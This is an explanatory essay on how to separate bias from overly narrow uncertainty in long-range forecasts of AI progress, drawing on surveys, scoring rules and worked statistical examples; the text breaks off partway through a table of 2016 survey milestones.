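# Bias and Spread as Sources of Error in Long-Range Forecasts of AI Progress

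## What bias and spread mean in forecasts of AI progress

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and when. The best-known ones concern events a decade or more away, such as the year in which machines outperform people at every kind of work. These forecasts can go wrong in two ways. *Bias* is a tendency for the centre of forecasts to miss in the same direction across a stated set of questions, as when a forecaster keeps naming dates that are too late. *Spread* is the width of the range of outcomes that one forecast allows for, and the usual error is to make it too narrow. Both errors can leave the real outcome outside the stated range, so they are easy to confuse. They have different remedies, and applying the wrong one can make a forecast worse.

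### Dates and levels

Some forecasts give the date when an AI system will first reach a milestone. Others give the level of a capability at a fixed date, such as how well the best system will do a certain thing at the end of 2027. That level is often measured with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Another measure is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps faster recently.

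The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that asked the same people to forecast both the level of a measure at a given date and the date it would reach a given level. Its panel includes AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who are generalist forecasters with a strong record on short-range questions. The measure was a stricter time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were within half an hour of each other: 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Their forecasts of when the figure would reach eight hours spanned nine years, with experts giving 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037.

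Forecasters can turn a level forecast into a date forecast by assuming a rate of growth. The AI Futures Project does this in the model that *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes, which uses METR's measurements to forecast when there will be an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Going from one-hour tasks to 256-hour tasks takes eight doublings, which is 56 months at seven months each and 40 months at five. A two-month error in the doubling time therefore moves the date by 16 months. Errors in level and date forecasts also have opposite signs, because when progress is faster than expected, level forecasts are too low and date forecasts are too late.

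*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is the milestone with the longest run of comparable surveys. AI Impacts, a research group, asks published AI researchers about it every few years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question is about feasibility, not adoption. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047.

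That number varies considerably with the wording of the question. Half the respondents were given probabilities and named the year by which each would be reached, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half were given years and estimated the probability for each, and their combined answer was 34 years away. When the survey asked about the automation of all *occupations* instead of all tasks, the answer was 2116. Nobody knows quite why. Definitions of HLMI also vary. Sarma and colleagues list an older one that requires only that machines can do most human professions as well as a typical human. It therefore helps to check that the forecast and the outcome refer to the same thing before calling a forecaster biased.

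### From a single year to a range

In an invented example, a forecaster in 2020 predicts that an AI system will be able to keep a small firm's books for a year without correction by 2035. That single year is a *point estimate*, which doesn't show how uncertain she is. Asked for more detail, she gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2042. Those are three points on her *probability distribution*, which assigns a chance to every possible year. Her *median* is 2035 because she thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive before then as after. Her *80% interval* runs from 2030 to 2042, with a 10% chance on each side. The interval extends further after the median than before it because the milestone could be delayed by decades but can't arrive before the forecast is made.

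Grace and colleagues build each respondent's distribution in much this way, by fitting a smooth curve through three points, each pairing a year with a probability.

Point estimates are easily misread. Many readers took the year in the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, as a prediction. *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median for the explosion in AI capability that the scenario describes had already moved to 2028 by publication, though 2027 was still his mode, the single most likely year. The gap between mode and median can be wide. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a later Kokotajlo forecast, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after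 2050. If such AI has not arrived by 1 January 2029, a critic who calls him wrong will be overlooking that he thought arrival by then was unlikely.

A forecast may also give some probability to the event never happening, or at least not happening this century. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, on a demanding definition. Assuming that happens, the median year is 2050. A single forecaster who held both views would give a 40% chance of it happening by 2050 and reach 50% some years later. Quoting 2050 as the median without that condition makes the forecast look earlier than it is.

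### Four ways the same forecast can turn out

We can learn little about the invented forecaster from one outcome, so suppose she made the same forecast for ten unrelated milestones, with a median of 2035 and an 80% interval from 2030 to 2042. If her median and interval width are both right, about eight of the ten milestones should fall inside the interval. The table shows four possible sets of outcomes.

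| What was wrong | Years in which the ten milestones arrive | Inside 2030–2042 | Misses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2028, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2036, 2037, 2039, 2041, 2045 | 8 | 1 early, 1 late | None |
| Interval too narrow | 2022, 2025, 2028, 2032, 2034, 2036, 2040, 2044, 2048, 2055 | 4 | 3 early, 3 late | Widen to 2025–2048 |
| Centre too late | 2022, 2025, 2026, 2028, 2028, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2039 | 5 | 5 early | Move six years earlier, to 2024–2036 |
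| Centre too late, interval too narrow | 2021, 2022, 2023, 2026, 2028, 2030, 2034, 2043, 2047, 2055 | 2 | 5 early, 3 late | Move six years earlier and widen, to 2022–2047 |

*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the outcome. Intervals that are too narrow for the actual errors are a sign of *overconfidence*. Coverage alone is not enough to tell whether the fault is bias or spread. Two forecasting histories can have similar coverage, such as four and five hits out of ten, even though the misses fall on both sides in one and all on one side in the other.

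Correcting for bias can make forecasts worse when the real fault is a narrow interval. Suppose that is the forecaster's only fault, and she reviews her forecasts at the end of 2028. Three milestones have arrived, in 2022, 2025 and 2028, all well before her median. She concludes that she is biased and moves the seven remaining forecasts six years earlier, to a median of 2029. All seven milestones then arrive after the new median, and the moved interval contains three of them, where the old one would have contained four. The mistake is easy to make because early arrivals are always observed first, so halfway through, even unbiased forecasts look too late.

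The opposite mistake is harder to spot. Suppose her median is six years too late, and she widens the interval to 2026–2048 without moving the median. The interval now contains eight of the ten outcomes, as an 80% interval should, but none fall in its last nine years. Anyone who plans around her forecast is preparing for the 2040s instead of the 2020s.

### Three widths that are easy to confuse

The width in the invented example is that of one person's forecast. Published charts of AI forecasts often show a different width, and it is not always clear which one.

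*One person's interval* is the range of outcomes that person thinks could happen. Kokotajlo's interval spans more than two decades. Ord's interval runs from 3 to 100 years away for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.

*Disagreement* is the difference between people's central estimates. It can be large or small regardless of how wide each person's own interval is. On yes-or-no questions, it is the difference between their probabilities. For example, Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

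The width of a combined forecast depends on how uncertain each respondent is, how much respondents disagree, and how their forecasts are combined. Grace and colleagues average the respondents' distributions. Suppose one person's 80% interval is 2030–2034 and another's is 2045–2060. The average has an 80% interval from about 2031 to the mid-2050s, wider than either person's, and a median somewhere near 2040, a year that neither of them thinks at all likely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of machine-learning researchers, instead takes the median across respondents of the numbers that describe each person's curve. The result looks more like one typical respondent's forecast, and disagreement widens it much less.

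Charts can leave unclear which kind of spread they show. A commentary called *How fast is AI going to develop?* reprints a chart of expected economic growth by Ezra Karger's team, with a shaded band around each line. The band runs from the median of the respondents' 10th percentiles to the median of their 90th percentiles, so it shows a typical person's interval. It would look the same whether the respondents agreed almost completely or disagreed widely. Grace and colleagues warn about another band, the statistical margin around their average. It was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the survey had about four times as many participants, which made the average more precise without making anyone more certain about the future. A reader could easily mistake the thinner band for growing agreement among researchers.

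The distinction matters when criticising a forecast. A combined interval 25 years wide can contain the outcome even if most of the people behind it were overconfident. Close agreement doesn't justify a narrow interval either. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction. This is called *shared error*, and forecasts affected by it do not count as independent tests because one cause moves many of them at once. Language models used as forecasters can also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three of them on questions with known answers and finds that all three overestimated how likely events were, so agreement among them would have been poor evidence that any of them was right.

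Ord argues that each person should widen their own interval because informed people disagree, and it is hard to be confident that one sees more clearly than they do. He suggests that mixing the forecasts of three experts with very different medians would be a reasonable approach. This seems sensible as a guard against overconfidence, at least for someone with no special reason to trust their own view. It offers much less protection against bias, because if all three forecasts are too late, the centre of the mixture will be too late as well.

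### How far ahead "long-range" is

There is no agreed definition of a long-range forecast, as the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* entry notes. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) defines it as a forecast of ten years or more, which is the sense used here. Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of such forecasts and found it hard to learn much from. Some old forecasts are easy to check, like one from 1980 that put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000. Others are too vague to check. A forecast from 1964 expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

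Most of these old forecasts also came without probabilities. A forecast that gives only a date has a centre that one can test for bias, but no stated spread to test.

Most scored AI forecasts looked only one to three years ahead. Superforecasters earned their reputation in the Good Judgment Project, a research team co-led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Muehlhauser notes that most of the project's forecasts covered one to six months. Skill at that range may or may not carry over to forecasts about 2045. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 scored about as well on a single year's developments as people who expected it later, which suggests that a short test can reveal little about long-range views.

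### Only one history

Longer forecasts and more patience would help, but the deeper problem is that AI progress happens only once, while a weather forecaster gets a new test every day. Sarma and colleagues make this point about artificial general intelligence, a one-time event with no record of resolved forecasts. A weaker version applies to the smaller milestones along the way. Unlike the ten unrelated milestones in the invented example, real ones depend on the same chips, the same investment and largely the same methods.

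Suppose AI progress exceeds a forecaster's median on all twenty questions they answered. If the questions were independent, an unbiased forecaster would have about a one in a million chance of this result, so bias would be the obvious explanation. If a single cause decided all twenty, such as whether larger models kept improving or stalled, the chance would be one in two. The real chance is somewhere in between, and the twenty results alone aren't enough to tell where. A run of misses in one direction can therefore come from either a lasting habit of expecting too little progress or one large surprise that a wider forecast would have allowed for.

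The HLMI survey results are consistent with both bias and a single surprise. The median forecast was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives a median of 2042 for the latest round, which researchers answered in December 2024. HLMI has not arrived, so these changes are revisions, not misses. All three revisions moved the date earlier, which could indicate bias, as if researchers were always catching up. But 13 of the 19 years came in one step, over the year that brought ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the shift could also mostly reflect a single surprise.

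The right correction depends on which reading is true. If researchers habitually name dates that are too late, 2042 is probably too late as well and should be moved earlier. If one surprise caused most of the shift, the median may already reflect it, and moving the median again would overshoot. In that case, the interval would need to be widened because it left too little room for surprises in either direction.

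## How to measure bias and spread separately

A few standard calculations can show how much of a forecaster's error comes from bias and how much from a badly judged spread. They all need a set of forecasts with known outcomes. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) calls it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate bias from random error in forecasts of a single event. Four possible sets of ten outcomes are enough to start with for the invented forecaster, whose median is 2035 and whose 80% interval runs from 2030 to 2042.

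### Signed errors

The signed error of a forecast is its centre minus the outcome. With dates, a positive error means the forecast was too late. The mean of the signed errors is the usual estimate of bias. Without the signs, forecasts five years early and five years late would both count as errors of five years, and a biased forecaster could look the same as an unbiased but imprecise one.

Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the *mean squared error*, which splits exactly into two parts:

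mean squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

The *variance* is the average squared distance of the errors from their own mean. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is easier to interpret because it is in years rather than squared years. The table shows the split for the four sets of outcomes.

| What was wrong | Mean error (years) | Median error (years) | Mean squared error | Bias squared | Variance | Standard deviation (years) |
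|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.7 | 0 | 23.3 | 0.5 | 22.8 | 4.8 |
| Interval too narrow | −1.4 | 0 | 100.4 | 2.0 | 98.4 | 9.9 |
| Centre too late | 5.3 | 6 | 50.9 | 28.1 | 22.8 | 4.8 |
| Centre too late, interval too narrow | 2.1 | 6 | 127.3 | 4.4 | 122.9 | 11.1 |

Bias accounts for 55% of the mean squared error when the only fault is a late centre, and for 2% when the only fault is a narrow interval. But neither part of this split depends on the forecaster's stated interval, so we can't use it to check whether that interval was too narrow. To check that, we compare the scatter of her errors with the width of her stated interval. If her distribution is roughly *normal* (the bell curve), an 80% interval is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so her 12-year interval implies a standard deviation of 4.7 years. That is close to the scatter of 4.8 years in two of the rows. In the other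 two rows, her interval should have been more than twice as wide.

The last row shows how one outlier can distort the mean. The typical milestone arrived six years before her median forecast, but the mean error is only 2.1 years because one milestone that arrived in 2055 lowers it by about 2.5 years. Milestones can arrive decades late, so the median error is worth computing too.

Forecast errors for quantities that grow exponentially should be measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a forecaster predicts METR's time horizon twice, first as 2 hours and then as 32 hours, and the outcome is 8 hours both times. In hours, her errors are −6 and +24, with a mean of +9, so she seems to expect too much progress. In doublings, her errors are −2 and +2, with a mean of zero. Doublings are the better unit because each one takes the same number of months when growth is steady. Logarithms also make the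 choice between minutes and hours irrelevant. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that under nearly all other rules for scoring intervals, a forecaster's points depend on the unit of the question. The logarithmic version does not work for quantities that can be zero or negative.

### Coverage and the side of the misses

The other measures are easier to compare in an example with no luck involved. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecast is that same distribution. Forecast A has the right width but is centred at 1, one standard deviation too high. Forecast B has the right centre but a standard deviation of 0.5, half the right width.

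A's 80% interval runs from −0.28 to 2.28 and contains 60% of the outcomes. B's runs from −0.64 to 0.64 and contains 48%. Comparing the share of misses on each side distinguishes bias from too narrow a spread. For A, 39% of outcomes fall below the interval and 1% above it. For B, 26% fall on each side.

With real data, coverage is imprecise unless there are many outcomes. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, computes it for a single date as the share of locations where the interval contained the actual value. An AI forecaster may have only ten resolved questions. Even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, six or fewer of the ten outcomes will fall inside the 80% intervals about 12% of the time. Coverage of 60% on ten questions is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

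The direction of the misses needs the same caution. When the invented forecaster's centre was too late, all five of her misses were early. If early and late misses were equally likely, five independent misses would all fall on the same side one time in 16. Comparing every outcome with her median of 2035 gives a stronger test because it also uses the hits. Eight milestones arrived before 2035, one in 2035 and one after. Without the tie, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 26.

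### The histogram of percentiles

Coverage reduces each outcome to a hit or a miss. We can keep more information by recording where in the forecast the outcome fell. If a forecaster gave a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the date it arrived, the outcome is at the 30th percentile of her forecast. For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100, so a histogram of them is flat.

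With five bars, a flat histogram has 20% of outcomes in each. Forecast A's bars hold 56%, 21%, 12%, 7% and 3% of outcomes from lowest to highest, a slope that indicates bias. Forecast B's bars hold 34%, 11%, 10%, 11% and 34%, a U shape that appears when forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails. A forecast with twice the right width would produce a hump, with 39% in the middle bar and 5% at each end.

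The tutorial for scores, a software package for evaluating forecasts, also summarizes the percentiles by their mean and variance. On a scale from 0 to 1, a flat histogram has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.083. A's mean is 0.24, while B's mean is exactly 0.5 and its variance is 0.15.

These shapes can mislead when a set of questions mixes different errors. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, a guide to the version of this chart that weather forecasters use, warns that unreliable forecasts can still produce a flat histogram. For example, if a forecaster's intervals were half the right width on half the questions and twice the right width on the rest, the five bars would hold 19%, 19%, 24%, 19% and 19% of outcomes. With only a few dozen questions, nobody could distinguish that histogram from a flat one.

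A U shape can also come from bias. Suppose someone's forecasts have the right width but are one standard deviation too high for robotics and one too low for software. The combined bars hold 30%, 14%, 12%, 14% and 30% of the outcomes, which looks like overconfidence. Separate histograms for the two fields would slope in opposite directions, so a claim of bias has to state which questions it covers.

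### The interval score and the log score

A single number makes forecasters easier to compare, but it can't be coverage, because anyone can get full coverage by stating very wide intervals. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose making forecasts as *sharp* (concentrated) as possible while keeping them calibrated. A score that rewards both sharpness and calibration has to be *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

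*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, shows that improper scores can favor forecasts that are far too narrow. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead. Each came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs were too similar. The typical error of their average was 3.30 millibars, but their typical spread was only 2.13. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied every forecast's standard deviation by the same factor and looked for the factor with the best average score. With four proper scores, the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the forecasts. With two improper scores that reward the probability placed at or near the outcome, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which made forecasts that were already too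 narrow at least 20 times narrower.

The *interval score* is a proper score that needs only an interval. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *x* with probability 1 − α, it is

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance of *x* below *l* or above *u*)

The last term is zero when the outcome falls inside the interval. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front of the score so that higher is better, but here lower is better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each year by which the outcome misses the interval adds as much to the score as ten years of extra width. The invented forecaster's 2030–2042 interval scores 12 if a milestone arrives in 2036 and 12 + 20 = 32 if it arrives in 2028.

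Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend examining the parts of the score separately, because the penalties for misses below and above can reveal bias. On average, A scores 5.34, with 2.56 for width, 2.74 for misses below and 0.04 for misses above. B scores 4.44, with 1.28 for width and 1.58 for misses on each side. The ideal forecast scores 3.51. Epidemiologists usually use a *weighted interval score*, which combines the median and intervals at several levels. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected pandemic forecasts for the United States, asked each team for 11 intervals.

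The *log score* needs a full distribution. It is the logarithm of the probability, or for a continuous quantity the probability density, that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln *p*(*x*)

The *loss* is how far a forecast's average log score falls below the ideal forecast's. A's loss is 0.50 and B's is 0.81. This means that, on geometric average, A gave the actual outcome 61% as much probability density as the ideal forecast did, and B gave it 45% as much.

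A does better on the log score and B does better on the interval score because the two scores penalize misses differently. The interval score's penalty grows in proportion to how far the outcome falls outside the interval. For a normal forecast, the log score's penalty grows with the square of the outcome's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Because B's standard deviations are small, an ordinary outcome can be several standard deviations from B's mean.

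Bracher and colleagues give a similar case with an outcome of 190. One forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, and the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The first has a slightly better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider tail gives 190 a little more probability. The second has a clearly better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9) because its values are closer to 190. If the outcome were the number of hospital beds needed, the second forecast would have led to better preparation. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the log score may be better where a single badly misguided forecast would do great harm.

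The choice matters when testing for intervals that are too narrow. The *continuous ranked probability score*, which the weighted interval score approximates, adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and a step at the outcome. By this measure, A is worse than the ideal forecast by 0.27 and B by only 0.05. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, show that the distance behind this score gives differences in width little weight when distributions are normal, so a comparison that relies on it can easily miss overconfidence. To address this, they split the distance itself. They compare the central intervals of two distributions at every level, counting differences in length as dispersion and the remaining displacement as shift. They applied this method to climate models' predictions of temperature extremes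 and found that most models were biased, some upward and some downward, and that most had distributions that were too wide.

### How wide a biased forecast should be

Forecasters don't always know which way they are biased, or they may have a bias they can't remove. Extra width can then limit the damage. Suppose outcomes have standard deviation σ, the forecast's centre is off by *b*, and the forecaster can choose only the standard deviation *s* of a normal forecast. The average squared distance between the outcome and the centre is σ² + *b*², by the same split as before. Apart from a constant, the average loss on the log score is therefore

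*L*(*s*) = ln *s* + (σ² + *b*²) / (2*s*²)

The first term is the price of width, and the second is the price of surprises. At the best width, the slope of *L* is zero:

1/*s* − (σ² + *b*²)/*s*³ = 0, so *s*² = σ² + *b*²

The stated standard deviation should equal the root-mean-square error, which includes bias. For forecast A, σ and *b* are both 1, so the best stated standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. Using that value cuts A's loss from 0.50 to 0.35. The table compares all four forecasts.

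| | Ideal | A | B | A widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Coverage of 80% interval | 80% | 60% | 48% | 79% |
| Misses below / above | 10% / 10% | 39% / 1% | 26% / 26% | 21% / under 1% |
| Interval score (lower is better) | 3.51 | 5.34 | 4.44 | 4.81 |
| Log-score loss | 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

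The widened forecast has almost perfect coverage, but nearly all of its misses are on one side, and 70% of the original loss remains. Only moving the centre would remove the rest. Widening helps more when the bias is large. With a bias of 3 standard deviations, the best width cuts the loss from 4.5 to 1.15, but with a bias of half a standard deviation, the loss only falls from 0.13 to 0.11. The right value of *s* also depends on the forecast horizon, because errors tend to grow with it. Whether to widen the forecast or move its centre is a separate decision, which depends on how well the forecaster knows the direction of the bias.

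### What pooling does to width

Averaging several people's distributions, as the AI Impacts survey does, produces a *pooled* forecast. Its variance has two sources:

pooled variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between their centres

If two forecasts are centred on 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, the variance within each is 25. Each centre is 10 years from their average of 2040, so the variance between centres is 100. The pooled variance is 125, which gives a standard deviation of 11.2 years. Disagreement between the forecasts accounts for four fifths of the pooled variance.

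The pooled width is the best width if one of the two forecasters is exactly right but we don't know which. A forecast centred on 2040 then has a bias of 10 years in an unknown direction, and the best-width formula gives *s*² = 25 + 100 = 125, the same as the pooled variance. But if outcomes are actually centred on 2025, the pooled forecast is off by 15 years and would need a standard deviation of 15.8.

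### How many questions there really are

All the tests above become more reliable with more questions, but only if the questions are reasonably independent. Suppose each of *n* questions has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the mean error is then

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

With independent questions it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that would be just as informative:

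effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten questions with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent questions. Asking more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces ten questions to about 5 independent ones.

Correlation between forecast errors can make estimates of bias much less certain. If the errors on ten questions are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, their mean has a standard error of 0.32, so a mean error of 1 would be strong evidence of bias. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.74, and the same mean error could easily be due to chance.

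Correlated errors also distort the split of the mean squared error. If an unbiased forecaster answers ten independent questions, on average 10% of her mean squared error will appear as bias squared. With a correlation of 0.5 between her errors, the share rises to 55%, the same as for the invented forecaster whose centre really was too late. Her errors also scatter less around their own mean, so she can look both biased and too cautious about width when she is neither. Correlation can affect histograms of percentiles too. *Rank Histograms and Correlations*, a study of temperature and wind forecasts for 90 US weather stations, finds that correlation over time changes their shape and describes a way to filter it out.

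For AI milestones, ρ is the number we would most like to know, and a single history reveals little about it.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues use a different method for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, separating three things: *bias*, a systematic tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low; *information*, how much the forecasts reflect what determines the outcome; and *noise*, variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

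They illustrate this with a forecaster who has to give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. With no information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. That variation reflects information, because it depends on how the first toss landed. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before seeing anything, and the 11-point error is bias. Someone who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise.

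The full model assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity is above zero, and that each forecaster has a reading of that quantity. Bias is the average reading minus the average true value, information is the covariance between reading and truth, and noise is the remaining variance in the reading. Satopää and colleagues fitted this model to geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. To try to improve forecasts, the project had given some participants a tutorial on probability, put some in teams, and each year made the top 2% superforecasters, who worked together.

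Training reduced noise but had almost no effect on bias. Among people working alone, noise fell from 0.91 to 0.70 on the model's scale, while bias went from 0.46 to 0.45. This was surprising because the tutorial was designed to correct biases. Teaming improved all three of the model's measures. When trained people worked in teams instead of alone, noise fell from 0.77 to 0.54, bias fell from 0.42 to 0.31, and information rose from 0.31 to 0.45. Superforecasters had the least noise and the most information. They also appeared to be less biased than ordinary trained teams, but the probability of that under the model was only 73%.

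Noise in this model overlaps with overconfidence but is not the same as spread. Because random variation pushes stated probabilities towards 0 and 1, Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, not bias. The results therefore suggest that training helps more with overconfidence than with a misplaced centre. Satopää and colleagues suggest this is because a forecaster can reduce noise just by avoiding extreme probabilities, whereas reducing bias may require finding a suitable group of past cases and working out how often the event happened in them. That seems especially difficult for a technology with no close precedent.

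*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, finds that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information. The average forecast from a survey of AI researchers may therefore be much less noisy than any one answer but still have most of the bias the respondents share.

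It is unclear how far these findings apply to long-range AI forecasts. The questions stayed open for at most 180 days, and most of the groups gave too much probability to changes from the status quo, whereas people whose predicted dates for AI progress are too late expect too little change. The project also deliberately chose varied questions, with an average correlation of only 0.12 between predictions on different events, and each comparison used between 87 and 191 questions. An AI forecaster with ten or twenty resolved questions, many of them correlated, provides far less evidence for estimating bias and spread.

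## Scoring forecasts of when AI milestones will arrive

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in *Computation* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and Minsky's had passed by the end of the 1990s on any ordinary reading of "generation". Failures like these have given AI forecasting a reputation for optimism, but they are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because forecasts of early dates can fail long before forecasts of late dates can be scored.

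### Why the expired forecasts were all too early

Suppose five people in 1965 named 1985, 2005, 2025, 2045 and 2065 as the year of human-level AI. By late 2026, the first three forecasts have proved too early, whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or in 2090. If it arrives in 2030, the other two will have been too late, and the middle forecast will have missed by only five years. If it arrives in 2090, all five will have been too early. Statisticians call this problem *censoring*, which means that the observation period ends before some of the outcomes are known.

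It helps to include forecasts whose dates have not yet passed. Three of the five dates have passed without the milestone being reached, so at least 60% of the forecasts were too early. A share of 90% would be strong evidence of a bias toward early dates. But the calculation requires every forecast people made, and those on record are a selected sample.

### Who goes on record

AI Impacts (2015) lists several reasons to expect early dates to be published more often than late ones. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer alarming claims. A book's subject can also affect which forecasts appear in it. If ten authors wrote about the year 2050, and each expected AI in a different decade of this century, those who expected it before 2050 would mention it and the others would probably leave it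 out, so someone collecting predictions later would find only the early half.

This problem affects surveys less because researchers ask everyone in the sample. AI Impacts therefore compared public statements with surveys and very roughly estimated that the median survey date was less than a decade later.

A second kind of selection also affects surveys. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and the most optimistic of those may be more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median for other AI researchers, and the gap between AI researchers and everyone else was several decades more. Much of the data came from these optimistic groups, as 13 of 41 public statements since 2000 were from AGI researchers, 16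 from other AI researchers and 6 from futurists.

AI Impacts treats those gaps as an upper limit on the bias, since AGI researchers might know more than the other groups. That caution looks wise now, because most other groups have since moved their forecasts earlier. A reader who had corrected for the bias by moving AGI researchers' dates two decades later would have moved them in the opposite direction.

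Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, used the collection behind these comparisons to analyse 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the date of their prediction. Experts' predictions also looked much like non-experts' and like predictions that had already failed, which suggested that expertise added little.

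AI Impacts later found faults in the data. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor had bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the collection counted Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but not Kapor's "no". It also included several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. Only the "within 70 years" answers were included, so the question's wording produced the estimate. AI Impacts corrected what it could. It also found a two-decade gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers, which suggests that treating "experts" as one group had hidden a real difference, though it doesn't show which group was right.

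### The milestones in the 2016 survey

Forecasts of smaller milestones resolve sooner. In 2016 Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers about 32 such milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, as well as about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened by 2023. Six milestones arrived earlier than the median and six were late, so he concluded that the researchers had no consistent bias. He counted a milestone as late if its median had passed and AI had not reached it yet, which partly addresses the censoring problem. He says it was hard and subjective to decide when AI first did something.

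Sorting his list by median date changes the picture.

| Median date given in 2016 | Milestones | Reached before the median | Reached in the median year or up to a year after it | Not reached by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| 2036–2066 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

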